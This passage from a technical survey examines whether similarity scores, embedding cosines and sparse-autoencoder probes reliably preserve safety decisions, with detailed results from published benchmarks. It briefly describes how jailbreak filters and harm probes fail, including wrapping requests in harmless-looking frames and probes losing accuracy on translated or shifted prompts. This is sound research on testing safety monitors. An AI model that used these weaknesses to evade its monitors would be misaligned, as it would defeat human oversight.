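A similarity score can guarantee good decisions if the tester knows how much of the variance the flag accounts for. Suppose the flag is +1 or -1 equally often, so it accounts for 1 out of a total variance of 100, and a reconstruction of the whole activation explains 99.9 percent of the variance. The mean squared error is then 0.1. The reconstructed flag has the wrong sign only if it is off by at least 1, which makes its squared error at least 1, so this can happen for at most 10 percent of inputs. In general, the error rate on a balanced flag is at most the unexplained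 share of the variance divided by the flag's share. If the reconstruction explains only 99 percent, the bound is 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Measuring the flag's share takes labelled examples, and a tester who has those can also test the decision directly.

### Sensitivity and specificity in real networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for the same failure in trained networks. They required a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and to ignore changes that do not (specificity). Most of their language experiments used BERT, a small language model from 2018.

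To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those that had the least variance. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured distance from the original exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after 97 percent of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, with chance at 50. Procrustes distance reached it with about 85 percent deleted and accuracy at 70 percent, and PWCCA with about 55 percent deleted and accuracy at 75 percent.

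PWCCA failed the specificity test. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in random seed than between the seventh layer and any other layer within one model. CKA did better, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

Ding and colleagues then quantified the comparison. In each collection of networks, they took the most accurate representation as the reference and used each measure to calculate how far the other representations were from it. They tested how well these distances ranked the representations by loss of accuracy, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

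| What varied | What they measured | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Deleted components and training seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a stress test with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
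| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a stress test with numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In the third row, the distances partly predicted which fine-tuned models would fail on unusual inputs, even though the models performed similarly on ordinary inputs and Ding and colleagues computed the distances only on ordinary inputs. In the last two rows, the measures did little better than chance. They also did little better than chance for image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures, with correlations of 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. These weak results are discouraging for safety testing, where the failures that matter often involve inputs unlike the ones in the test set.

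*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, ran 24 measures through six tests on 14 network architectures and seven datasets, and found none that works everywhere. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can distinguish groups of networks trained on different labels, with different shortcuts in the data, or with different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether it scores neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

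The shortcut test comes closest to a safety question because it concerns whether two networks rely on different information. Klabunde and colleagues added features to the training data that revealed the correct label to varying degrees. On the vision example they report in detail, CKA separated the groups of networks perfectly, with a score of 1.00. On BERT it scored 0.38, and the best measures, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, scored 0.64.

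CKA ranked first for language in the ReSi tests but did poorly when Ding and colleagues deleted components. Both results can hold because the ReSi tests compare networks that differ in their training, or different layers of one network, and none of them removes information from a fixed representation. Someone evaluating compression should give more weight to the deletion test.

### Stitching one network to another

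Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, measures what a representation can be used for. The experimenter cuts two trained networks in half, freezes the halves, and connects the first half of one to the second half of the other through a small trainable layer, usually a linear map plus a constant. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the intact network that supplied the second half. In a test of compression, the first half can supply the compressed activation, and the score then shows whether the rest of the network can still perform its task.

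The result of stitching depends on how the connecting layer is trained. Researchers usually train it on the task itself, but Balogh and Jelasity found that this makes stitching a poor measure of similarity. They compared layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance passed this check every time. Stitching trained on the task passed in 64 percent of cases for one type of image classifier and 24 percent for another. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the connecting layer learning to produce activations that the second half of the network would never normally receive but that happen to lead to the right answers.

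They recommend fitting the connecting layer to reproduce the activations that the second half normally receives, without using the task's labels. With this method, stitching passed the within-network check every time. Between networks, it found the right counterpart for 66 percent of layers in the first type of classifier, compared with 35 percent when the connecting layer was trained on the task.

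The failure of task-trained stitching as a similarity measure matters less for decision tests, because a high score still shows that the information needed for the tested decision is present and that a simple map can extract it. A high score does not show that the two representations are alike, or that the map will work on other kinds of input.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use the concept of usable information to put stitching and similarity scores into one framework in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty about a target that a given family of predictors can achieve from a representation. They prove that training a stitching layer on a task amounts to estimating how much usable information about the task one representation has and the other lacks. The estimate covers only one direction, and two representations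 are equivalent for a task only if stitching works both ways. Because the original representation determines the compressed one, the informative test is to stitch the compressed version into the part of the network that normally takes the original as input.

Two representations can be defined as representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input, which makes them equivalent for every task that depends only on the input. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, high similarity on a task was common even where the representations differed greatly. As representational similarity approached its maximum, stitching became almost certain to preserve more than 95 percent of the accuracy.

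That last finding probably does not carry over to a small safety flag. Almudévar and Ortega tested the classification tasks the networks were trained for, or coarser versions of them, and training tends to make the information for such tasks prominent. Their theorem requires a lossless mapping between the representations. In the two-direction example, the topic-only version has a similarity of 0.99 on their scale but gives no information about the flag. They did not test transformers, so it is unknown how well their measurements apply to language models.

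### What an average over tasks leaves out

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) make the strongest case for CKA in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They define a task as a list of target values, one for each input. For each of the two representations being compared, they find the linear readout, a weighted sum of the representation's columns, that best matches the targets under a penalty on large weights. They then measure agreement between the two readouts by multiplying their outputs input by input and adding up the products.

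Their main result is that this agreement, averaged over many tasks and scaled so that identical representations score 1, equals linear CKA if the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Penalizing large outputs instead of large weights gives the mean squared canonical correlation. Procrustes distance is stricter than these averages. A small distance implies a small average difference between the readouts, but that difference can also be small when the distance is large, if the representations differ in many directions at once.

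A high CKA therefore indicates that linear readouts of the two representations agree on average over a very wide range of tasks, and the tester does not have to specify any of them. This is valuable for a representation that will serve many purposes.

The average can stay high even when agreement on one task is lost, as the two-direction example shows. With a penalty on large weights, a readout's output is proportional to the variance of the direction it uses. When the original representation is compared with itself, predicting the topic contributes 99², or 9,801, to the total agreement, and predicting the flag contributes 1. Removing the flag reduces agreement on the flag task to zero but lowers the total only from 9,802 to 9,801, a drop of about 0.01%.

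CCA weights all directions equally, but this only slightly increases a small direction's effect on the score. BERT's standard version, for example, has 768 entries per activation. If a reconstruction of the same size replaces the flag with noise but is otherwise exact, its mean squared correlation with the original is still about 767/768.

Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score, the lowest agreement on any task, but it can't distinguish the topic-only version from a perfect copy of the original. Both score 0 because a readout of centered columns cannot predict a target that is the same for every input. They also raise the option of comparing readouts for a fixed target of interest. With the flag as the target, the agreement for the topic-only version is zero, so the loss is obvious. But this is a decision test with a linear reader, and someone must name the decision and label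 the inputs.

### Equal scores for networks that behave differently

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes measures of this kind because they summarize what can be read from a whole population of neurons but do not show how the individual neurons are organized. The researchers trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In half of the networks, an extra training objective pushed each neuron to specialize in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 percent, and CKA was 0.976 for both groups. Procrustes similarity and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between pairs of inputs in two representations, also did not differ significantly between the groups.

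On heavily blurred digits, average accuracy was 31.8 percent for the ordinary networks and 28.2 percent for the specialized ones. The difference is small, and a lack of significant differences in the scores does not prove that they were equal. For someone who only wants to know whether a decision survives compression, how neurons are organized matters only when it affects behaviour on inputs outside the test, as it did with the blurred digits.

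In a second experiment, which is closer to compression, Bertram and colleagues compared a small subset of a population of neurons with the whole. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, CKA and RSA were already close to their maximum with 5 percent of the neurons, even when these were chosen at random. In one dataset from the visual cortex, a subset of neurons with similar response profiles scored nearly as well on the correlation-based measures as a subset spread over the whole population. But a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the stimulus with an accuracy of only 0.20 from the subset with similar profiles, compared with 0.80 from the spread-out subset.

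### Small samples and the choice of inputs

CKA in its standard form is also biased upward when a test set has few inputs and the representations have many columns. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two tables of unrelated random numbers. If both have P columns and n rows, it simplifies to

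CKA ≈ P / (P + n + 1)

For activations with 4,096 entries, the expected score is 0.29 with 10,000 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 100. Labelled safety cases are expensive, so test sets commonly contain only a few hundred. At that size, a score of 0.95 may not be evidence of similarity.

Murphy and colleagues showed that the problem also arises with real data. They compared image classifiers with human brain recordings, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. For one type of recording, standard CKA was the same before and after shuffling. Debiased CKA, a corrected version that ranges from −1 to 1, was zero for both shuffled and random data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, where adding noise to a representation raised standard CKA.

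According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations when the experimenter samples only some of the neurons and some of the inputs. This mainly affects brain recordings, since a developer can usually record every entry of a model's activation, but it could affect a test that samples entries to save memory.

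Even an unbiased score depends on which inputs the tester compares. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, studied this with vowels, whose acoustic arrangement is known independently of any model. Using RSA, they found that trained speech models reproduced that arrangement better than simple spectral features did, with an advantage of 0.0545. Comparing different vowels, while keeping the number fixed, changed the result by 0.146 on average, whereas increasing the number from five to 28 changed it by only 0.005.

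The two-direction example behaves the same way. On a broad sample of requests, the topic has variance 99 and the topic-only version gets a CKA of 0.99995. If the tester picks requests on nearly the same topic, half of them authorized, the topic's variance might fall to 0.1. The same compressed version then scores 0.1 / √(0.1² + 1²), or about 0.10. A similarity score can therefore be sensitive to the relevant fact if the inputs differ mainly in that fact. Choosing such inputs requires most of the work of a decision test, although the score itself uses no labels.

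### Where these measures are useful

Similarity scores are most useful when there are many candidates and nobody has specified a decision yet. A developer with several hundred compression settings can compute debiased CKA for all of them on unlabelled text, discard those that score no better than a shuffled control, and save the more demanding decision tests for the rest. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure. Procrustes distance is worth computing as well, because CKA is very insensitive to directions with little variance.

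This kind of screening suits compression for general use, but it is a bad way to choose an input for a controller with a single task, because the best candidate may discard nearly everything the task doesn't need. In the two-direction example, a screen would first reject the version that keeps only the flag.

A developer also needs a reference point to judge whether a score is low. Ding and colleagues used the distance between networks trained from different random seeds. For a compression method already in use, the developer can compare the score with those of earlier versions on the same inputs. A sudden drop after an update is a reason to repeat the decision tests.

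Ding and colleagues give another reason to compute similarity even when decision tests are available, which is that a handful of probes may miss some differences between representations. They found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary inputs often differed widely on unusual ones. If a compressed representation passes its decision test but has a much lower similarity score than its predecessor, it has lost something the test does not cover. The developer can then look for inputs on which the two versions differ most and check whether any require a decision that the test left out.

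## Cosine similarity and the limits of text embeddings

CKA compares whole sets of representations. Text embeddings allow a simpler comparison. One model places every text in the same space, so a system can compute the cosine similarity of any two.

### From text to vector to decision

An embedding model computes a vector for each token and then combines these into one. A common method is mean pooling, which *InGuard* (2026), a safety filter for image generators, uses in this form:

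ē = Σ mᵢeᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the vector of token i, and mᵢ is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the vector for "not" gets a weight of one twentieth, although "not" also affects the vectors of the words around it. Most models then scale the result to length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings equals their dot product.

Developers usually train these models by contrast. They take a text q, a text p⁺ that should end up close to it, and several texts p⁻ that should end up far away. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a standard loss of this kind, in which sim is cosine similarity:

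loss = −log [ exp sim(q, p⁺) / (exp sim(q, p⁺) + Σ exp sim(q, p⁻)) ]

In the original version of this method, the distant texts are random ones from the training set. A model can usually separate those by topic, so training does little to make it represent negation.

Search components use the finished vector to find a query's nearest neighbours, while filters can apply a similarity threshold. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The filter stores embeddings of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and flags a new prompt if its cosine similarity with any of them reaches a threshold chosen on validation data.

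The remaining option is to train a classifier on labelled vectors. *InGuard* uses a small network to rate a prompt for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. This classifier receives only the average of the token vectors, but the image generator uses the vectors themselves, so a detail lost in averaging can still affect the image. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) averages the activations at one layer of the language model that is about to answer, and a network with two hidden layers uses this average to predict whether the prompt is harmful. *OMNIGUARD* uses similarity only to choose the layer, based on a score for how closely the model aligns different languages, or images and their captions.

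### Cosine scores that training leaves undetermined

Much of the recent criticism of cosine similarity goes back to Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), three researchers at Netflix, who asked *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. With X as the table of users and items, and A and B as the learned tables, they compared two training objectives:

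1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA are the user vectors. The part multiplied by λ penalizes large values. Objective 1 depends on A and B only through their product, so multiplying a column of A by some number and dividing the same column of B by it changes neither the predictions nor the loss. It does change the angles between items, as in this small example:

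| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predicted interest | Cosine of the two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| (6, 1) | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

All three rows describe the same recommender. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. In Steck and colleagues' simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable rescalings of one trained model produced very different item similarities. Objective 2 has a unique solution apart from rotations, which don't change cosine similarity, but the researchers leave open whether its similarities are the best available.

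The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but did not test any. Bouhsine (2026) replies in a short note, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, that the problem comes from training on raw dot products and computing cosines afterwards. If training keeps every vector at length 1, as is common for contrastive text models, an arbitrary rescaling would break that constraint. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, because the rescaling has already changed the vectors' directions.

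Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because stretching one coordinate while shrinking another can leave particular vectors at length 1. For example, if the two items in the first row of the table are scaled to length 1, this rescaling can change their cosine from 0 to 0.5. But no such rescaling would normally keep thousands of texts pointing in varied directions at length 1, so the conclusion probably holds for text encoders. Steck and colleagues had suggested training on cosine similarity as a remedy.

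The scale of cosine scores differs between models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examined sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity. Most models gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. A threshold tuned on one encoder therefore can't be assumed to work on another. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes checking whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder by measuring how unevenly its vectors spread over the available directions.

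*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes replacing cosine with a score that reaches its maximum when the entries of two vectors have the same rank order, even if the vectors are not proportional. On 11 embedding models, this score agreed better than cosine with human ratings of sentence similarity. But Cao points out that such ratings mainly reflect shared topic, so better agreement with them is little evidence that a score can distinguish a permission from a prohibition.

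### Which sets of documents a search can return

An agent that is about to send customer data abroad may need two company rules at once, one on customer data and one on foreign recipients. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions are needed if some query must be able to retrieve every possible set of k documents out of n. They require each relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one, and prove that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

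d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The proof is a packing argument. Queries that retrieve different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes limits how many there can be.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, so the bound matters mainly for queries with hundreds of relevant documents.

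Two later papers suggest that dimension is less of an obstacle. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) shows that if relevant documents only have to score higher than irrelevant ones by some amount, however small, the necessary dimension is proportional to k and does not depend on the number of documents. Rounding or noise would erase such small differences, so *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest margin that any number of dimensions allows. It proves that a dimension of order k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to come within a constant factor of that margin, so the required dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, n.

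Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things a person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents are correct answers. The correct answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 documents. The table gives recall, the percentage of the correct documents that appear in the top 100 or top 2 results, alongside scores on BEIR, a standard search benchmark.

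| Method | BEIR | LIMIT, top 100 of 50,000 | LIMIT, top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | 62.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embed | 62.7 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| GritLM | 57.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| E5-Mistral | 57.1 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Promptriever | 56.4 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 55.2 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | – | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 (word matching) | – | 93.6 | 97.8 |

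The best model on BEIR ranks second to last among the single-vector models on the full LIMIT test, so a general benchmark score is poor evidence that a search component will find the right pair of policies.

A shortage of dimensions cannot explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough to retrieve any pair of 46 documents. An encoder they trained on LIMIT's own test queries reached 98.4 percent recall in the top 10 with 32 dimensions, but training on similar queries about other attributes gave at most 2.8 percent. The vectors can hold the necessary information, but the encoder did not learn a way of encoding it that generalizes to new attributes. The loss function may be part of the reason, since Bangachev and colleagues found that a sigmoid loss needs far fewer dimensions than the contrastive loss most text encoders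 use.

The documents contained enough information to answer the queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received them and all 46 documents at once. Word matching is not a general solution, because the score of BM25, a word-matching method, fell by more than 89 percent when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms.

### Negations and exceptions

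Cao tested how encoders treat a sentence and its negation. One example compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a near-paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models gave the negation the higher cosine similarity, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight, bge-base, scored the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

Cao then repeated the comparison on STSB, a standard collection of sentence pairs. For pairs that people had rated as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 51.6 percent of cases. For pairs rated as nearly identical in meaning (0.8 to 1), the partner was closer in 77.3 percent of cases, leaving almost a quarter in which it was not.

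The NevIR benchmark tests how well search models handle negation. Each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and a model succeeds only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time, but MPNet, a widely used encoder, succeeded 8.1 percent of the time. A model can do worse than chance because it fails whenever it prefers the same document for both queries.

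They then trained MPNet further on 248,000 examples that treated a hedged version of a sentence ("I will probably go") as close to the original and a negated version ("I will not go") as distant from it. Its NevIR score rose to 40.6 percent. ExcluIR tests queries that contain exceptions, such as a request for all of an actor's films except a named one. MPNet's score on that test rose from 69.3 to 73.1 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

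Another version of MPNet, which other researchers had trained on negation data, scored 18.1 percent on NevIR, but its score on ExcluIR fell to 46.8 percent, so training on "not" did not help it handle "apart from". Truong and colleagues' model also got worse at general retrieval tasks, where its average fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Retraining an encoder to improve it for one decision can therefore make it worse for another.

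Neither benchmark covers authorization, such as whether a manager has approved a transfer, so these scores do not estimate the error rate for that decision.

### A permission and a prohibition

Consider three instructions to an email assistant, with invented embeddings of length 1. The coordinates stand for topic, choice of words, and permission.

| Instruction | Embedding | Cosine with A | Correct action |
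|---|---|---|---|
| A: You may delete the archived emails without asking me. | (0.995, 0, 0.1) | 1 | delete |
| B: You may not delete the archived emails without asking me. | (0.995, 0, −0.1) | 0.98 | ask |
| C: Clear out the archive whenever you like. | (0.8, 0.592, 0.1) | 0.81 | delete |

Suppose the assistant's software stores A as an example of permission and accepts any instruction that is similar enough to it. At a threshold of 0.9, the software accepts B, the prohibition, and rejects C, the second permission. At 0.8 it accepts all three, and at no threshold does it accept C without also accepting B.

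The information is still in the vector. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate gets all three right. The software could also recover that coordinate from cosines, by storing B as an example of prohibition and subtracting an instruction's cosine with B from its cosine with A. The topic cancels out, leaving 0.2 times the last coordinate. This difference is therefore a simple linear classifier, whereas the cosine with a single example mostly measures topic.

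Real encoders show some of this structure. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines text embeddings from models that place images and captions in one space. Changing "X" to "not X" moved the embedding by 31 percent of its length. For vectors of length 1, that distance corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, which a similarity threshold would treat as nearly identical. The shifts for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62 with one another, so "not" moves embeddings in a fairly consistent direction. Ranking by that direction gave an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the signal exists but is far from reliable.

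Cao gives more direct evidence that cosine similarity can fail to reflect information in a text embedding. For triples of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, he calculates how much each dimension raises the sentence's cosine with the paraphrase relative to its cosine with the negation. He then gives the most useful dimensions more weight. He does not change the encoder, and reweighting its output cannot add information about the sentence, yet he reports significant improvements on both simple and complex negation tasks. When a cosine threshold fails to separate sentences that differ in a relevant fact, the embeddings may therefore still contain that fact.

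Safety classifiers can use such directions, but a high score on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts does not show that they do. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and the harmless ones are about cooking, a classifier can separate them by topic alone. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) is a prompt filter built on embeddings from the BGE family. Adding an adversarial suffix, which is mostly meaningless text, hardly affects detection because the harmful instruction still dominates the embedding. Wrapping the request in a harmless-looking frame moves the embedding between the harmful and benign clusters, where the classifier is least reliable.

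*Reflex-Guard* also states that reliable classification requires a minimum distance between the average harmful and average benign embedding. But this distance does not determine whether the groups can be separated. A linear rule separates A and B perfectly although they are only 0.2 apart, and groups whose averages are far apart can overlap heavily. A better test is whether the classifier can distinguish pairs like A and B on topics and in wordings absent from its training data. Success shows that the vector contains the permission and that this classifier can use it, but failure could be due to the classifier rather than the vector. A language model's answers from the full text show only whether the text contained the permission.

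## Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can train classifiers, called probes, to test what a language model's internal activations contain, as they can with text embeddings. They can train one probe on the raw activation and another on a compressed version to measure how much worse compression makes a decision, such as whether a request is harmful. Much of this work compresses activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

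### Training and scoring a probe

A researcher runs the model on labelled prompts and records the activation at one layer, often at the last token, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then. The most common probe is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the activation and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the correct labels get high probabilities. A penalty discourages large weights. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, shrinks all of them, while an L1 penalty, on their absolute values, sets many to zero.

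The researcher then scores the probe on prompts that were not in the training set. An activation has thousands of entries, and when there are more entries than training prompts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the activation contains the label.

The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value of p than a randomly chosen negative one. It is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one. If a new style of prompt lowers all values of p without changing their order, the AUC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold may miss every harmful prompt.

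### Information that a given probe can use

A probe's score depends on the type of probe as well as on the representation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built this into the definition of information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. For a family V of permitted predictors, the usable information that a representation Z carries about a label Y is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

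H_V(Y | Z) is the average of −log₂ q for the best predictor in the family V, where q is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label given Z. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for the best predictor in V that does not use Z. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

The two differ in the earlier example of a monitor for data transfers, where the four equally common combinations have these correct answers:

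| Sender in Europe (s) | Recipient in Europe (r) | t = max(0, s + r − 1) | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

The first two columns determine the answer, so their mutual information with it is one bit. Logistic regression on those columns can do no better on average than predicting 50 percent every time, so their usable information is zero. Adding the third column raises the usable information to one bit, because s + r − 2t equals 1 for the transfers to flag and 0 for the others. The data processing inequality still holds because it applies to mutual information, which is still one bit.

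A sparse autoencoder computes its features by applying a nonlinear function to the raw activation. A linear probe could therefore do better on the features than on the activation, even though the features contain no information that the activation lacks.

### How an SAE encodes an activation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, give the standard design as two equations:

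h = max(0, W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The code h lists the strength of every feature, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Each column of W_D is the direction in which one feature moves the reconstruction. The code has more entries than the activation, often tens of thousands, but most of them are zero for any one token. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

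The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes active features costly, and a larger λ gives a sparser code.

This objective does not depend on which facts matter for a decision. Suppose a fact moves the activation a distance m along a direction of length 1 that no other feature covers. A feature of strength h in that direction contributes (m − h)² + λh to the loss, which is lowest at h = m − λ/2, or at h = 0 if m is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, the code records a fact with m = 3 as h = 2.5 and omits a fact with m = 0.4, even if a safety decision depends on it. Newer designs avoid shrinking strong features but still discard weak ones. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU SAEs keep those above a learned threshold.

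Sparsity can also distort the features that remain. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which can occur when one concept implies another. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use one fewer active feature by learning one feature for pigs and another for all other mammals. A monitor that watches only the apparent mammal feature will miss pigs. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent requests for weapons might be inactive for a type of weapon that has its own feature. A monitor using only the general feature would then miss those requests, even though the full SAE code would still contain the information.

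### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of these probes with ordinary ones. It covers 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a message is toxic, a sentence is grammatical or a headline appeared on a front page. The main tests used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B language model.

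Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trained on the features whose average strength differed most between the two labels, usually 16 or 128 of them. Five baseline methods used the raw activations instead: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Choosing by test score would have favoured SAEs, because some of the many SAE probes would do well by luck. They ran the procedure once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added, so the difference estimates what SAEs add for someone who can already train ordinary probes. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average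 performance.

They had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for overfitting. They tested four such conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | no meaningful average gain |
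| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | worse than logistic regression on average |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test examples, such as translations | often worse than logistic regression |

The validation data no longer resembled the test data under label noise and covariate shift, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The main results without covariate shift also held on Llama-3.1-8B, except on a few datasets where SAE probes did better.

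A good feature can fail after a distribution shift. In one dataset, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature's automatically generated description referred to mentions of living rooms but did not indicate that the feature worked only in English.

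Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological weapons, using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt rather than its strength at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. When they also gave the baselines access to all tokens, through a probe that learned which ones to weight, the share fell to 8.7 percent, so much of the apparent advantage had come from reading more of the prompt. In a blog post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that early gains kept disappearing in the same way once they found a strong baseline.

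They also tested on/off coding of the features. Another group had reported that this coding improved SAE probes on safety-related datasets, but in these tests it made the probes worse. The result matters for the controllers that Li and Shen studied because some of them receive features in this form.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison for a single safety decision, whether a user was asking for something harmful. A prompt kept its harmful label even if a jailbreak got the model to comply, so the probes could not rely on predicting refusals.

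The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless transformations absent from the training set. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

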